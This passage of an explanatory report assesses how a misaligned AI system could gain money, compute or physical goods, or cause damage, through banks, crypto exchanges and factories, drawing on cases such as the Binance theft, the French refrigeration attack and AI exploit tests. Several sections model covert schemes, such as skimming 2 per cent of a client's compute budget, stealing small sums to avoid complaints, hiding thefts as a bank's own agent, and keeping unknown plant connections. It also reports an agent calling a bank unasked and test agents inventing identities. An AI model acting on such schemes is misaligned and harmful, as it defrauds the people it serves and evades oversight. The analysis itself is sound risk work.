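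On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' devices, one of which had permission to install programs on Binance's systems. Nine days later the hackers used stolen login details to run a program that got the company's signing system to authorise the transfers. As in Bangladesh, the victim's own system approved the payments. Binance had found no evidence that the hackers stole a wallet's secret key.

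The transfers were also harder to stop than a bank payment. According to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026), the hackers used a feature of the Ethereum network to keep moving funds after the exchange had halted withdrawals.

Human thieves used the AI tool, and nothing Binance reported suggests that it acted on its own. But the case shows how much an internal tool can reach. If the tool could control engineers' computers because Binance had permitted it to, a misaligned system in its place would not have needed the fake interview or the infected laptop. It would still have needed access to the signing system, which the hackers gained using stolen login details.

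Who carried out the theft is disputed. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group, two days after the theft. It did not publish its evidence, according to The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026), but three blockchain analysis companies had already found links to earlier North Korean thefts. North Korea denied involvement. President Trump said soon after the FBI's announcement that "We don't know if it's North Korea", but the Justice Department stated as fact in November that North Korea was responsible. The links to earlier thefts make North Korea the most likely culprit on the public evidence.

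### Money that everyone is watching

By 3 November, Binance reported that it and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, mostly in stablecoins, or 45 per cent of the total. In *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*, the US Department of Justice announced a court claim to $1.1 billion in USDC, and the US Secret Service said its investigators froze some funds within minutes.

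The thieves kept the rest but have struggled to use it. Three weeks after the theft, the analysis company Elliptic thought the thieves had probably turned very little into ordinary money, according to The Block's *Binance hack laundering ramps up as $149 million in bitcoin mixed* (2026). About $2.35 billion was in wallets linked to the theft. Because the blockchain is public, anyone can see when those coins move, and an exchange that accepts them risks having a court seize them.

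Launderers try to break the trail by swapping currencies and mixing their coins with other people's. By 20 November they had mixed about $149 million of bitcoin, roughly 90 per cent of it since the Tuesday of that week, or about $40 million a day. At that pace, mixing $2.35 billion would take around two months, and the launderers would then still have to find buyers.

Each step also costs money. On one service that swaps currencies, the thieves lost about 12 per cent to fees and poor prices. Three steps at that rate would leave them with about 68 per cent of the original sum. North Korea can accept losing a third of the money and waiting for years, but an AI system that needs to pay for servers within a month cannot.

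A misaligned AI system would probably do better to steal less, because a theft from fewer accounts is less likely to draw a complaint. Suppose it takes $50 from each of 100 bank accounts, and each customer has a 1 per cent chance of noticing and complaining. The chance that nobody complains is about 37 per cent. If it takes $50 from each of 1,000 accounts, that chance falls below one in 20,000. The smaller theft yields only $5,000, but that would have covered what the hacker who attacked 1,200 websites in September 2026 spent on AI.

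To spend even $5,000, a misaligned AI system would need a way to pay that the seller accepts. Companies that rent out computers usually require a card or bank account in the customer's name, so the system would need a false identity, a stolen account or a person to act as its front. Criminals regularly obtain all three. In AISI's tests, agents have invented identities without being told to, but the tests have not shown that those identities would satisfy a bank.

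### Customers' agents in bank accounts

Some AI agents already have access to bank accounts because customers shared their passwords with them. *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, Axios, 22 October 2026) cited unnamed people who said major American banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts. Most of these agents had the customer's permission but not the bank's. Some had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their instructions.

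AI agents often get access to financial accounts in ordinary ways. Mother Jones gives the example of Muse, Meta's personal agent, which connects to a customer's accounts through Plaid, a service that many budgeting apps also use, to analyse their spending.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that customers had shared their passwords with most of these agents and that such cases were "in no way cyberattacks". Mills largely agreed, saying in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that the agents were not hacking or emptying accounts and were mostly following their users' instructions. She gave the example of one agent that went further and called a bank to complain without consulting the customer.

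Morgan Stanley denied having seen any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Mills's sources said the bank had begun to block outside agents. It may have done so as a precaution.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "unauthorised". A bank would call an agent unauthorised if it paid a customer's electricity bill against the bank's rules, but that agent is doing what its user wants and is not misaligned. An agent that complains to the bank unasked has overstepped, though harmlessly. Nobody has reported an agent stealing money. The evidence for overstepping is weak, because it comes from unnamed sources and the banks often cannot tell whether a customer asked for an action.

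That last problem may be the most serious. A bank that cannot tell a helpful agent from a misbehaving one has to treat them alike. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted outside agents, and the broker Charles Schwab blocked unauthorised ones. Most banks allow or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see balances and payments but not move money. Sacks also suggested read-only access as a compromise.

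Read-only access would prevent theft through the agent, but not the loss of private information. It would also guard against bank runs accelerated by agents that are only doing what their owners want. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. If millions of people let similar agents move their savings at the first sign of trouble, a false rumour might empty a bank even faster.

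### How automated trading amplifies an error

Financial markets have already had failures in which many programs reacted to one another. On 6 May 2010, an American fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the US stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' joint report, the fund set the program to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's total trading volume, whatever the price.

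This rule would have been fairly safe if heavy trading had meant that there were plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-speed trading firms were buying contracts and selling them to one another within seconds. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together kept only about 200. If the market traded 50,000 contracts in a minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If the same contracts changed hands twice as often, it would try to sell 9,000, even though no new buyers had arrived.

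In what became known as the flash crash, share indices that were already down 4 per cent fell by another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, and a few shares traded for a penny. The futures exchange's systems then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices regained most of their losses within about half an hour. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he never meant to fulfil, and he pleaded guilty to related charges. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed.

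Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 through its own mistake in installing new software. A technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. Orders meant for the new software set off an old, unused function on that server, which kept buying and selling because it received no signal that the customers' orders were complete. It turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight had to find rescuers within days.

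Knight Capital's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers fail in the same way.

American regulators have since strengthened the rules that halt trading. If the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all US share trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 per cent, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. A separate rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price hits a set limit and stays there for 15 seconds.

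A trading halt stops programs from reacting to one another and gives people time to check whether a price makes sense, but it does not limit how much a single firm can lose. Firms need their own limits, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight Capital $12 million for having inadequate ones. Cryptocurrency exchanges have no common halt, so a pause on one does not stop trading on the others.

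An AI system could try to profit from causing a crash. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value and regained it within minutes. Anyone who had bet on the fall could have made money, but they would have needed a brokerage account, investigators look closely at who traded just before such an event, and exchanges can cancel the trades. A false report is therefore a more reliable way to cause damage than to make a profit.

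### What financial authorities fear

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 governments set up after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. In August 2026, he warned about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). He called its cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026).

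Bailey wanted firms to prepare for disruption that hits several of them at once, or the technology they share. Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability* reports his view that reliance on a handful of technology providers could undermine confidence in the whole system. He also said many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

Suppose ten banks each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious outage on a given day. If the outages are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail together is too small to matter. If all ten depend on one supplier with a 1 per cent daily chance of failing, they will all fail together on about one day in a hundred. Each bank looks as reliable as before, so a regulator who examined them one at a time would miss the difference.

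The Bank of England had similarly concluded in July that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures (summary reprinted in EIN Presswire's *Financial Stability Report*, 2026). It also described stretched share prices and more borrowing by investors. An outage would do more harm in such a market, because investors who had borrowed to buy shares might be unable to sell them or to meet demands for cash.

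Loss of confidence could outlast the outage. In its 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that smaller American banks had modest but fairly persistent deposit withdrawals after cyberattacks. The IMF had not yet seen a cyberattack that threatened the whole financial system.

These institutions exist to prepare for bad outcomes, and their warnings do not include estimates of how likely those outcomes are. Bailey's concern about speed and scale applies equally to criminals and misaligned AI systems, although he wrote his letter after AI agents had attacked outside organisations during tests.

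### What a misaligned AI system could achieve

An attacker could plausibly do serious damage. The T2 failure delayed wages and pensions without an attacker, and a deliberate attack on a shared supplier could affect many more banks. Corrupted records are probably the worst case, because a bank can reopen after a power cut but cannot do so safely without knowing how much each customer has. A system seeking money would have little reason to corrupt records or cause outages, since it would need working banks. Damage seems more likely to be a by-product of an agent trying to finish a job, or of many programs reacting to one another, as in the 2010 flash crash.

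Small gains are more likely than large ones. The Binance thieves took so much in one day that the FBI, stablecoin issuers and several analysis companies pursued them. An AI system benefits from money only if it can spend it without drawing attention, and the easiest way to do that may be to use a budget it already controls.

An AI agent that manages a company's $100,000 monthly budget for rented computers could order 2 per cent more than the company needs and use the extra for itself. At $3 an hour for a powerful AI chip, that $2,000 would keep one chip running for about 28 days. If the agent worked for 10,000 such companies, it could keep about 9,000 chips running. No bank would see a suspicious payment, because every invoice would come from a genuine supplier. But the companies renting out the chips might notice thousands of customers running the same unexplained work, and one careful audit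 could expose the scheme.

An AI system could keep stolen bitcoin indefinitely. The 18,270 bitcoins taken directly from Binance, worth about $1.2 billion, had not moved three weeks later, and nobody can take them back without the thieves' key. Control of a bank would be harder to keep, because the bank's managers can cancel an intruder's access, regulators can replace the managers, and a central bank can refuse to settle the bank's payments. The system would have to defeat all of them or persuade them that nothing was wrong.

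A misaligned AI system would find it easier to exploit a bank if it worked for that bank. The limits that banks imposed in October apply to customers' agents. Those agents' mistakes could cost the bank money, while their makers keep the customers. A bank's own agents could save it money, so it has more reason to trust them with payments and records. If such an agent approved payments, matched them with invoices and investigated discrepancies, it could conceal its own errors or thefts from the staff who relied on its reports. The old banking rule that one person should not both make a payment and check it would help, provided the bank did not give both jobs to copies of the same model.

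## What an attacker could gain or damage in manufacturing

An attacker who gets into a factory's computers can stop production much more easily than profit from it. A thief can move stolen money within seconds, but a factory needs materials, working machines and deliveries before it produces anything of value.

### From the sensor to the office

In a car plant, newly painted bodies pass through an oven that has to stay close to a set temperature. A sensor measures the temperature, and a small, rugged computer called a controller adjusts the burner to keep it there. Several more layers of computers sit above the controller.

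| Layer | What it does in the paint shop | Possible effect of a wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and burners | Measure and produce heat | One oven drifts from its target |
| Controllers | Adjust the burners continuously | Spoiled paint, or an oven that shuts itself down |
| Supervisory software | Shows operators every oven and lets them change the targets | Trouble in several ovens at once |
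| Production system | Decides which cars to paint and in what order | The wrong cars, or none |
| Office network | Orders paint and handles invoices | The plant runs out of work or materials |

Many plants also have a separate safety system that shuts the equipment down when a reading becomes dangerous, regardless of commands from the other computers.

Supermarkets have a simpler arrangement. Small controllers run the compressors, fans and heaters in each refrigerated cabinet, and a supervisory controller manages settings, schedules and alarms for the whole shop (IlSoftware.it, *Hacker sabotano i frigoriferi*, 2026).

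Firewalls between the layers are supposed to stop someone who breaks into an office email account from sending commands to an oven. The separation is often incomplete because the business needs the layers to communicate. The office sends orders down and needs production figures back. Equipment makers want to diagnose faults remotely, and maintenance staff bring in updates on laptops and USB drives.

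In 2026, the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed people who protect industrial systems. Forty-four per cent named devices reachable from the internet as a way in for attackers, up from 33 per cent a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). Twenty-four per cent named the portable equipment that staff carry into plants, including plants with no internet connection.

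Flaws in this equipment also stay unpatched for a long time. The owner of a machine that runs day and night has to test an update and wait for a planned stop before installing it. Jason Pearce of Claroty, an industrial security company, says in ACS's *French fridge hacks could 'absolutely' happen in Australia* that this can take weeks or longer.

### Why stopping a plant is easier than running one

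An attacker can stop a plant by disabling any one of the things it needs. The attack that halted production at Jaguar Land Rover hit the company's IT systems, so the attackers did not need to know how to build a car or operate a robot.

Damaging equipment is harder than stopping production because the attacker has to reach the right controller and know which command would harm that particular machine. The command also has to get past the operators and any safety system. If the attacker misjudges the command, the machine may shut down safely, which would stop production without damaging the equipment.

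Making a plant produce what the attacker wants is harder still, because everything has to be right at once, whereas spoiling a single setting or delivery may be enough to stop the plant. Suppose a new product depends on 200 settings and deliveries, and the attacker gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are unrelated, all 200 will be right only about 13 per cent of the time.

A factory's engineers deal with this problem by making trial parts, measuring them and adjusting the machines. An intruder would have to do the same, and workers would notice that the line was making something nobody had ordered.

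The order has exceptions, since damaging a controller is easier than damaging the machine it controls. In late December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 renewable energy sites in Poland, but electricity generation and heat supply continued, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure*. The official account, CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, also covers an attack on a manufacturing company.

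### Four attacks compared

| Case | Preparation | Knowledge of the equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Years of work and a physical copy of the target | Extremely detailed | About 1,000 centrifuges lost, which Iran replaced |
| Triton, 2017 | Intruders in the company's network from about 2014 | Detailed knowledge of one make of safety controller | Two emergency shutdowns and no known explosion or injury |
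| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Not publicly known | Apparently none of the production line | Five weeks without production |
| French refrigeration, 2026 | A search for controllers on the internet | Modest | About 700 sites hit, with spoiled food and some fires |

Stuxnet changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly one in nine of those installed. Although the attack was exceptionally well prepared, Iran could repair the damage and went on enriching uranium, and the attackers gained no say in what the plant produced.

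In 2017, hackers used a program called Triton to attack the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Disabling such a system doesn't cause an accident by itself, but it removes a protection the plant would need if something else went wrong. Although the hackers had years of access, Triton only triggered emergency shutdowns in June and August, and the second led to its discovery. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian defence research institute over the attack.

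Of the four attacks, the one on Jaguar Land Rover required the least knowledge of industrial equipment and probably caused the largest financial loss. An AI system whose only goal was economic damage would have little reason to learn how a factory's controllers work. Skill with operational technology (OT) matters more to an attacker who wants to injure people, or to destroy or use machines.

### The attack on French refrigeration

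On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers across France and made fridges and freezers heat their contents, in some cases to 50°C. The victims included supermarkets, an abattoir and several food-processing plants, and officials recorded at least 15 fires, according to Libnanews' *Refrigerator attack* (2026). Food plants, drug warehouses and chemical manufacturers use similar controllers.

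A cyberattack on refrigerators in French supermarkets hit at least 350 shops, with no ransom demand or claim of responsibility, according to early reports such as The Korea Times' *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility*. The finance minister soon raised the figure to about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets but said the country's food supply was not at risk (Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack targets refrigerators at French supermarkets*).

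The attack seems to have been easy because many controllers were directly reachable from the internet, so the attackers did not have to get through an office network first. Two days later, Reuters could still find at least 4,500 control pages for equipment from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, but could not tell how many were vulnerable. Danfoss said many of the affected units were too old to receive security updates.

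Shops connected their fridges because European food-safety rules require time-stamped temperature records and an alarm, and because a connection lets technicians make repairs remotely, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*. Claroty's Amir Preminger told the magazine that the attack was unsophisticated but clearly deliberate, since nobody could start the heating by mistyping a number.

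The damage varied by shop. A manager in Normandy threw away €3,000 of food. His equipment was working again the same day, but he expected restocking to take nearly a week (The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*). Near Bordeaux, another manager learned of the attack about five hours after it probably began, when a driver found that the sprinklers had flooded the stock room.

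If all 700 sites had lost €3,000 of food, the total would have been €2.1 million. Intermarché's chief executive expected national losses to exceed "tens of millions of euros", according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*. The higher figure may mean that other shops lost much more food, or that fires, repairs and lost sales made up most of the difference. Even so, the attack probably cost a small fraction of what the Jaguar Land Rover attack did.

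Ken Munro, a British security specialist, initially thought "kids messing around" could be behind the hack of French supermarket fridges, and doubted that a government would attack only some of one country's fridges. On 9 November, France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that investigators found Iranian internet addresses, words in Farsi and methods the unit had used before. *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (Al-Monitor, 2026) describes the hack as the first large-scale cyber sabotage on French territory. Iran denied involvement.

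Nobody has established that the attackers used AI. A technician saw several settings change every second, which suggests automation, but an ordinary program could change them that fast.

Attackers can also repeat the method. Danfoss reported attacks on 16 supermarkets in Russia and 40 in Israel in 2022, according to Security Buzz's *AI Finds Refrigeration Flaws in Hours as Known Vulnerabilities Leave Supermarkets Exposed* (2026). Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) noted that a separate attack on an Israeli food-processing plant made a refrigeration unit fail. In November 2026, unidentified attackers hit supermarkets in ten more European countries, according to UA.News's *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*.

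### How much work AI can save an attacker

Claroty had found three flaws in a Danfoss refrigeration controller before the French attack. Accounts differ on whether the flaws became public in 2025 or 2026, because the details came out in stages. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the first flaw on 20 May 2025, in *Danfoss AK-SM 8xxA Series*. Its updated notice, *ICSA-25-140-03* (2025), added the other two on 26 August. Danfoss lists its own warnings under March and August 2025.

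The later date, 9 August 2026, is when Claroty's detailed description, Zaltzman's *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food*, appeared. All three flaws were therefore public in 2025, and owners of equipment that Danfoss still supported had more than 13 months to install the fixes before the attack.

After the attack, Claroty tested how quickly an AI model could reproduce the flaws. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was far from the most capable model available. *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) reports that the model and a researcher took full control of a laboratory device in about 28 minutes, and that the AI use cost about $6.

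The model started from public descriptions of the flaws. It confidently pursued a wrong explanation of one flaw until the researcher redirected it and gave it a better analysis tool. This is good evidence that AI makes known flaws easier to exploit, but weaker evidence that a model could have done the whole job alone.

The test also provides little evidence of how the French attackers worked. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *28 minutes et 6 dollars* (2026) points out that the test does not show that they used AI. ACS reports that they used one of the flaws Claroty found, but Claroty says the route they took is unconfirmed.

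Finite State, another security company, gave its AI tool the same kind of software without telling it what to look for. The tool found two of the three flaws within hours, according to Security Buzz. That is closer to independent discovery, but the company did not demonstrate a complete remote attack.

AI can still have difficulty attacking industrial equipment. The security company Forescout used Claude to adapt its working attack on one industrial controller to a similar model. The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and left the controller unusable, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Experiment*. A Forescout researcher told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had needed help deciding what to exploit and how. Disabling a controller might be enough for sabotage, but it would not help an AI system trying to use the factory.

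The consulting firm Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, ran a more ambitious test on a mock factory with hundreds of devices. The AI models had no engineering documents but met all eight attack goals, including taking control of a robotic arm and moving it, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026). In one run, a model went from breaking through the outer defences to acting in the control layer in just over 16 minutes.

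The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's normal commands, so a skilled engineer could have done the same things more slowly. Firewalls and other defences delayed them, and in one run a local setting stopped them from starting a motor remotely. People also had to approve each physical action. Moving the arm shows that the models could reach a machine, but they did not have to manufacture anything, so the test does not show that they could run a production line.

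A convincing written plan is even weaker evidence. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems, and judged the plans from the best three workable in about 90 per cent of attempts. But some plans left out essential steps or relied on access the models did not have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. A plan missing one essential step could fail completely at a real plant.

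Thapa and colleagues expected this mixture of results in their survey of research up to January 2026. They concluded that AI can make it easier to adapt IT methods to OT, but that an attacker still needs to understand the industrial process, its safety limits and the particular site. The Booz Allen test suggests that models can now work out much of a plant's layout on their own. It provides less evidence that they can understand the process, because a temperature that ruins one product may be normal for another, and the network may not reveal which product the plant is making.

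AI can help defenders by sorting alarms, summarising incidents and deciding which flaws to fix first. Thapa and colleagues argue that operators have to meet stricter standards than attackers because defensive tools must respond in time and raise few false alarms. A defensive AI that checked 10,000 commands a day and wrongly blocked one in a thousand would interrupt the plant ten times a day, and the manager would probably switch it off, though the same error rate would be more than good enough for an attacker.

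### Buying goods instead of seizing a factory

An AI system might be able to obtain physical goods by ordering them from contract manufacturers, without controlling a factory. These companies make parts to other companies' designs, and some let customers upload a drawing, see a price and pay online. An agent with a browser and a payment account could do all of this, and a carmaker's purchasing agent might do it every day with permission.

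Remote laboratories run experiments that customers specify over the internet. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built on GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and carried them out with laboratory robots. People moved plates between some of the machines but did not make the decisions. The researchers gave the system its task and equipment, so they showed that it could direct an experiment, but not that it could open an account with a laboratory as an unknown customer.

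Several checks stand between an order and a useful product:

- The supplier wants payment from a customer it can identify, particularly for a large order.
- Software or an engineer checks whether the part can be made, and a person may ask what it is for.
- Some goods require a licence, and many companies that make DNA to order check both the requested sequence and the customer.
- Someone has to receive the delivery, assemble the parts and test them.

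Suppliers' early checks on orders for ordinary metal parts or circuit boards are a fairly weak defence against a misaligned AI system. They establish that the customer can pay and that the machines can make the part, but a supplier that sees only one bracket cannot tell what the finished device will do. The checks are much stronger for dangerous materials and complete weapons, although how strict they are varies by country and supplier.

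Assembly and testing would probably be the harder obstacle. An AI system could hire people for that work, but it would still have to wait for each delivery. Suppose a team takes one week to design a part and two weeks to have it made and delivered. An AI that designed it a hundred times faster would cut the cycle from 21 days to just over 14. If the device needed ten rounds of correction, the project would still take almost five months.

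Trying to obtain advanced computer chips would be a particularly poor choice for an attacker. Few companies can make them, and those companies know their customers and require large payments long before delivery. An AI system that needed computing power could get it much sooner by renting existing machines.

No public report appears to describe a misaligned AI system ordering parts for a purpose of its own. Investigators would have strong evidence for this route if they found an agent that had set up a supplier account without permission, bought parts unrelated to its job and arranged for someone to assemble them. An agent that ordered too many parts for its employer would be much weaker evidence, because it could have done so by mistake.

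### What an AI system could do with a plant

An attacker could plausibly cause serious damage without the skill of Stuxnet's makers. In the six months before the Booz Allen report, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed those incidents to AI, but Booz Allen's models have shown several of the skills needed for such attacks.

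A misaligned AI system would usually gain nothing from stopping a factory, so, as in finance, any damage would more likely be a by-product of its task. For example, an agent told to reduce a paint oven's energy use might override a temperature limit that prevented it from reaching its target.

Some factories have already given AI access to their control systems. In the SANS survey, 37 per cent of organisations were using or testing AI in industrial operations. Of the AI systems in regular operation, 26 per cent could send data or commands back to control systems, and respondents did not know whether another 26 per cent could.

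Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends checks between the AI and the controller to reject values outside the equipment's limits, restrict how quickly a value can change and require a person to approve changes that affect safety. These checks work the same way whether a command comes from a criminal, a misaligned model or an engineer who makes a mistake. They would not stop an AI system from making poor products with settings within the permitted range.

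An attacker would gain only modest resources from most factories. It could copy designs, customer records and passwords, and a rival company might pay for some of them. But industrial controllers are far too weak to run a large AI model, and finished goods stay in a warehouse until someone collects them. An AI system that managed both orders and stock records could divert goods more easily, though a worker counting the stock might notice.

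Lasting control of a factory is currently the least credible of the three outcomes. A plant's owner can disconnect the network or cut the electricity, and its workers can refuse to load materials into the machines. Even attackers who knew a plant extremely well have so far been able to damage or stop it but not run it for themselves.

An attacker could keep a weaker form of control for longer through a connection the owner doesn't know about. An industrial AI system may combine one company's model, another's cloud service and a third's equipment, and the SANS report found that none of the companies documents whether the combination can send commands to the machines. The owner may therefore leave such a connection in place after removing everything else. Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting an AI system's permissions and connections from the start and keeping a way to undo its actions.

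More automation would make it more plausible that a misaligned AI could gain lasting control of a plant. The warning sign would be a plant that could run for months without staff while a single AI system chose its products, ordered its materials and arranged its repairs. The owner could still cut the power, but might have nobody left who knew how to restart the plant without the AI.

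## Whether an attack could be contained and repaired

Defenders can fix a flaw before anyone uses it, or remove an attacker afterwards and rebuild what it damaged. AI helps organisations that repair their software quickly but leaves slower ones more exposed. If defenders discovered a misaligned AI system, it would need somewhere else to run, and no public test has shown that one could support itself for long outside its developer's computers.

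### Why speed matters more than discovery

Knowledge of a flaw is equally useful for repairing and exploiting it. An attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and install it on every affected computer.

Suppose an attacker and a defender discover the same flaw on the same day. The attacker needs five days to build an attack and the defender needs 45 to repair the flaw, so it is open to attack for 40 days. If AI raises the number of such discoveries from 10 a year to 100 and repairs get no faster, the average number of flaws open to attack at any time rises from about one to about 11.

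A finished repair stops every attacker who knew about the flaw, which gives defenders an advantage. Defenders can also search new code before attackers have had much time to study it. OpenAI reports that its researchers found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and that Google fixed three of them within days of their introduction. Two days before a hacking contest, Mozilla repaired a Firefox flaw that GPT-5.5 had found, and five of the six planned attacks on Firefox were withdrawn.

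However, defenders need to find nearly all the flaws. Suppose an attacker finds 20 flaws in a program whose developers have already repaired 90 per cent of such flaws. If the two searches are unrelated, the attacker has an 88 per cent chance of holding at least one that still works. If the developers have repaired 99 per cent, the chance falls to 18 per cent.

### What Glasswing and Daybreak have fixed

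In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview before any public release. Within weeks the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them (14 per cent) by 22 May.

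Part of the delay was normal, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average.

Most of the backlog remained several months later. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's claims with its published records. Anthropic's models had reported 26,153 possible flaws, but the records listed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard, which is still less than 2 per cent of the possible flaws reported. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws.

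The backlog is probably less dangerous than it appears from these numbers. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. The security specialist Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had not released enough detail for outsiders to judge its data.

Companies can fix their own code faster because they do not have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic's business customers used another Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders access to its cybersecurity models and tools. *Daybreak* (2026) reports that people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed since March, and that software had marked another 500,000. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they do not show how many findings an attacker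 could have used.

Daybreak also pays security engineers to check findings and write fixes for open-source projects. According to Engadget, they identified 51 issues across 19 projects in the first week, and 19 of those issues were soon fixed. This fix rate of 37 per cent is well above Glasswing's early rate. The sample is small and the projects had volunteered, but the engineers' help probably contributed to the higher rate.

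### How long a repair takes to arrive

A repair protects only the computers that have it installed, and attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The delay in installing the PHP repair of 21 October 2026 is unusually easy to see, because outsiders can often tell which version of PHP a website runs.

IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) followed 87,865 websites that still needed the PHP2Shell patch on 22 October. Where a hosting company installed updates for its customers, about 96 per cent of the sites had a fixed version within two days of the patch's release. On cloud servers whose owners had to install the patch themselves, the share was about 13 per cent after two days and 23 per cent after two weeks. Some of those servers may have had a patch that did not change the version number.

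The number of vulnerable PHP services fell quickly at first, then more slowly. Installations of the fix surged for two days, but 32.5 million services were still vulnerable after nearly a week, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). About 29 million remained vulnerable after two weeks.

Even owners who installed the repair as soon as it came out could have been attacked first. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the repair was released, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Someone also leaked details of the flaws on an internet forum on 20 October, the day before the release.

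Outsiders cannot count repairs inside banks and factories in the same way. A bank has good reason to test an update with its payment systems before installing it, because a faulty update could stop payments. Factories are probably even slower to install updates, since they often have to wait for a planned shutdown.

Repairs to the PHP2Shell flaw in PHP were slow, but two weeks after the release nobody had confirmed a large-scale compromise, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). Of about 19,000 devices found in one investigation, attackers had selected only 240 as targets.

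AI could remove much of the protection that came from having to adapt the attack to each server. In a test that the security company Hacktron ran and described in *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, the best models adapted the attack to a new target within hours, but the open-weight models failed.

### The outages of November 2026

Installing repairs faster also means more changes to working systems. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in one monthly update in 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. If each repair had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, the chance of at least one such outage from a monthly update would rise from about 1.7 to 13 per cent.

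In mid-November, outages hit several large American organisations within a week. Senator Mark Warner saw no sign of a coordinated cyberattack and suggested that the rush to fix flaws found by AI was straining networks, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026). Explanations from the organisations and other officials only partly support him.

| Organisation | Public explanation | Link to security repairs |
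|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A network change exposed a defect in a fix it had been installing since the summer | Possible |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Replacing copper cable flooded an older system with data | None apparent |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Not stated |
| Apple | An internal update | Not stated |
| National Security Agency | Maintenance, with patching keeping some systems from restarting | Stated by the Director of National Intelligence |

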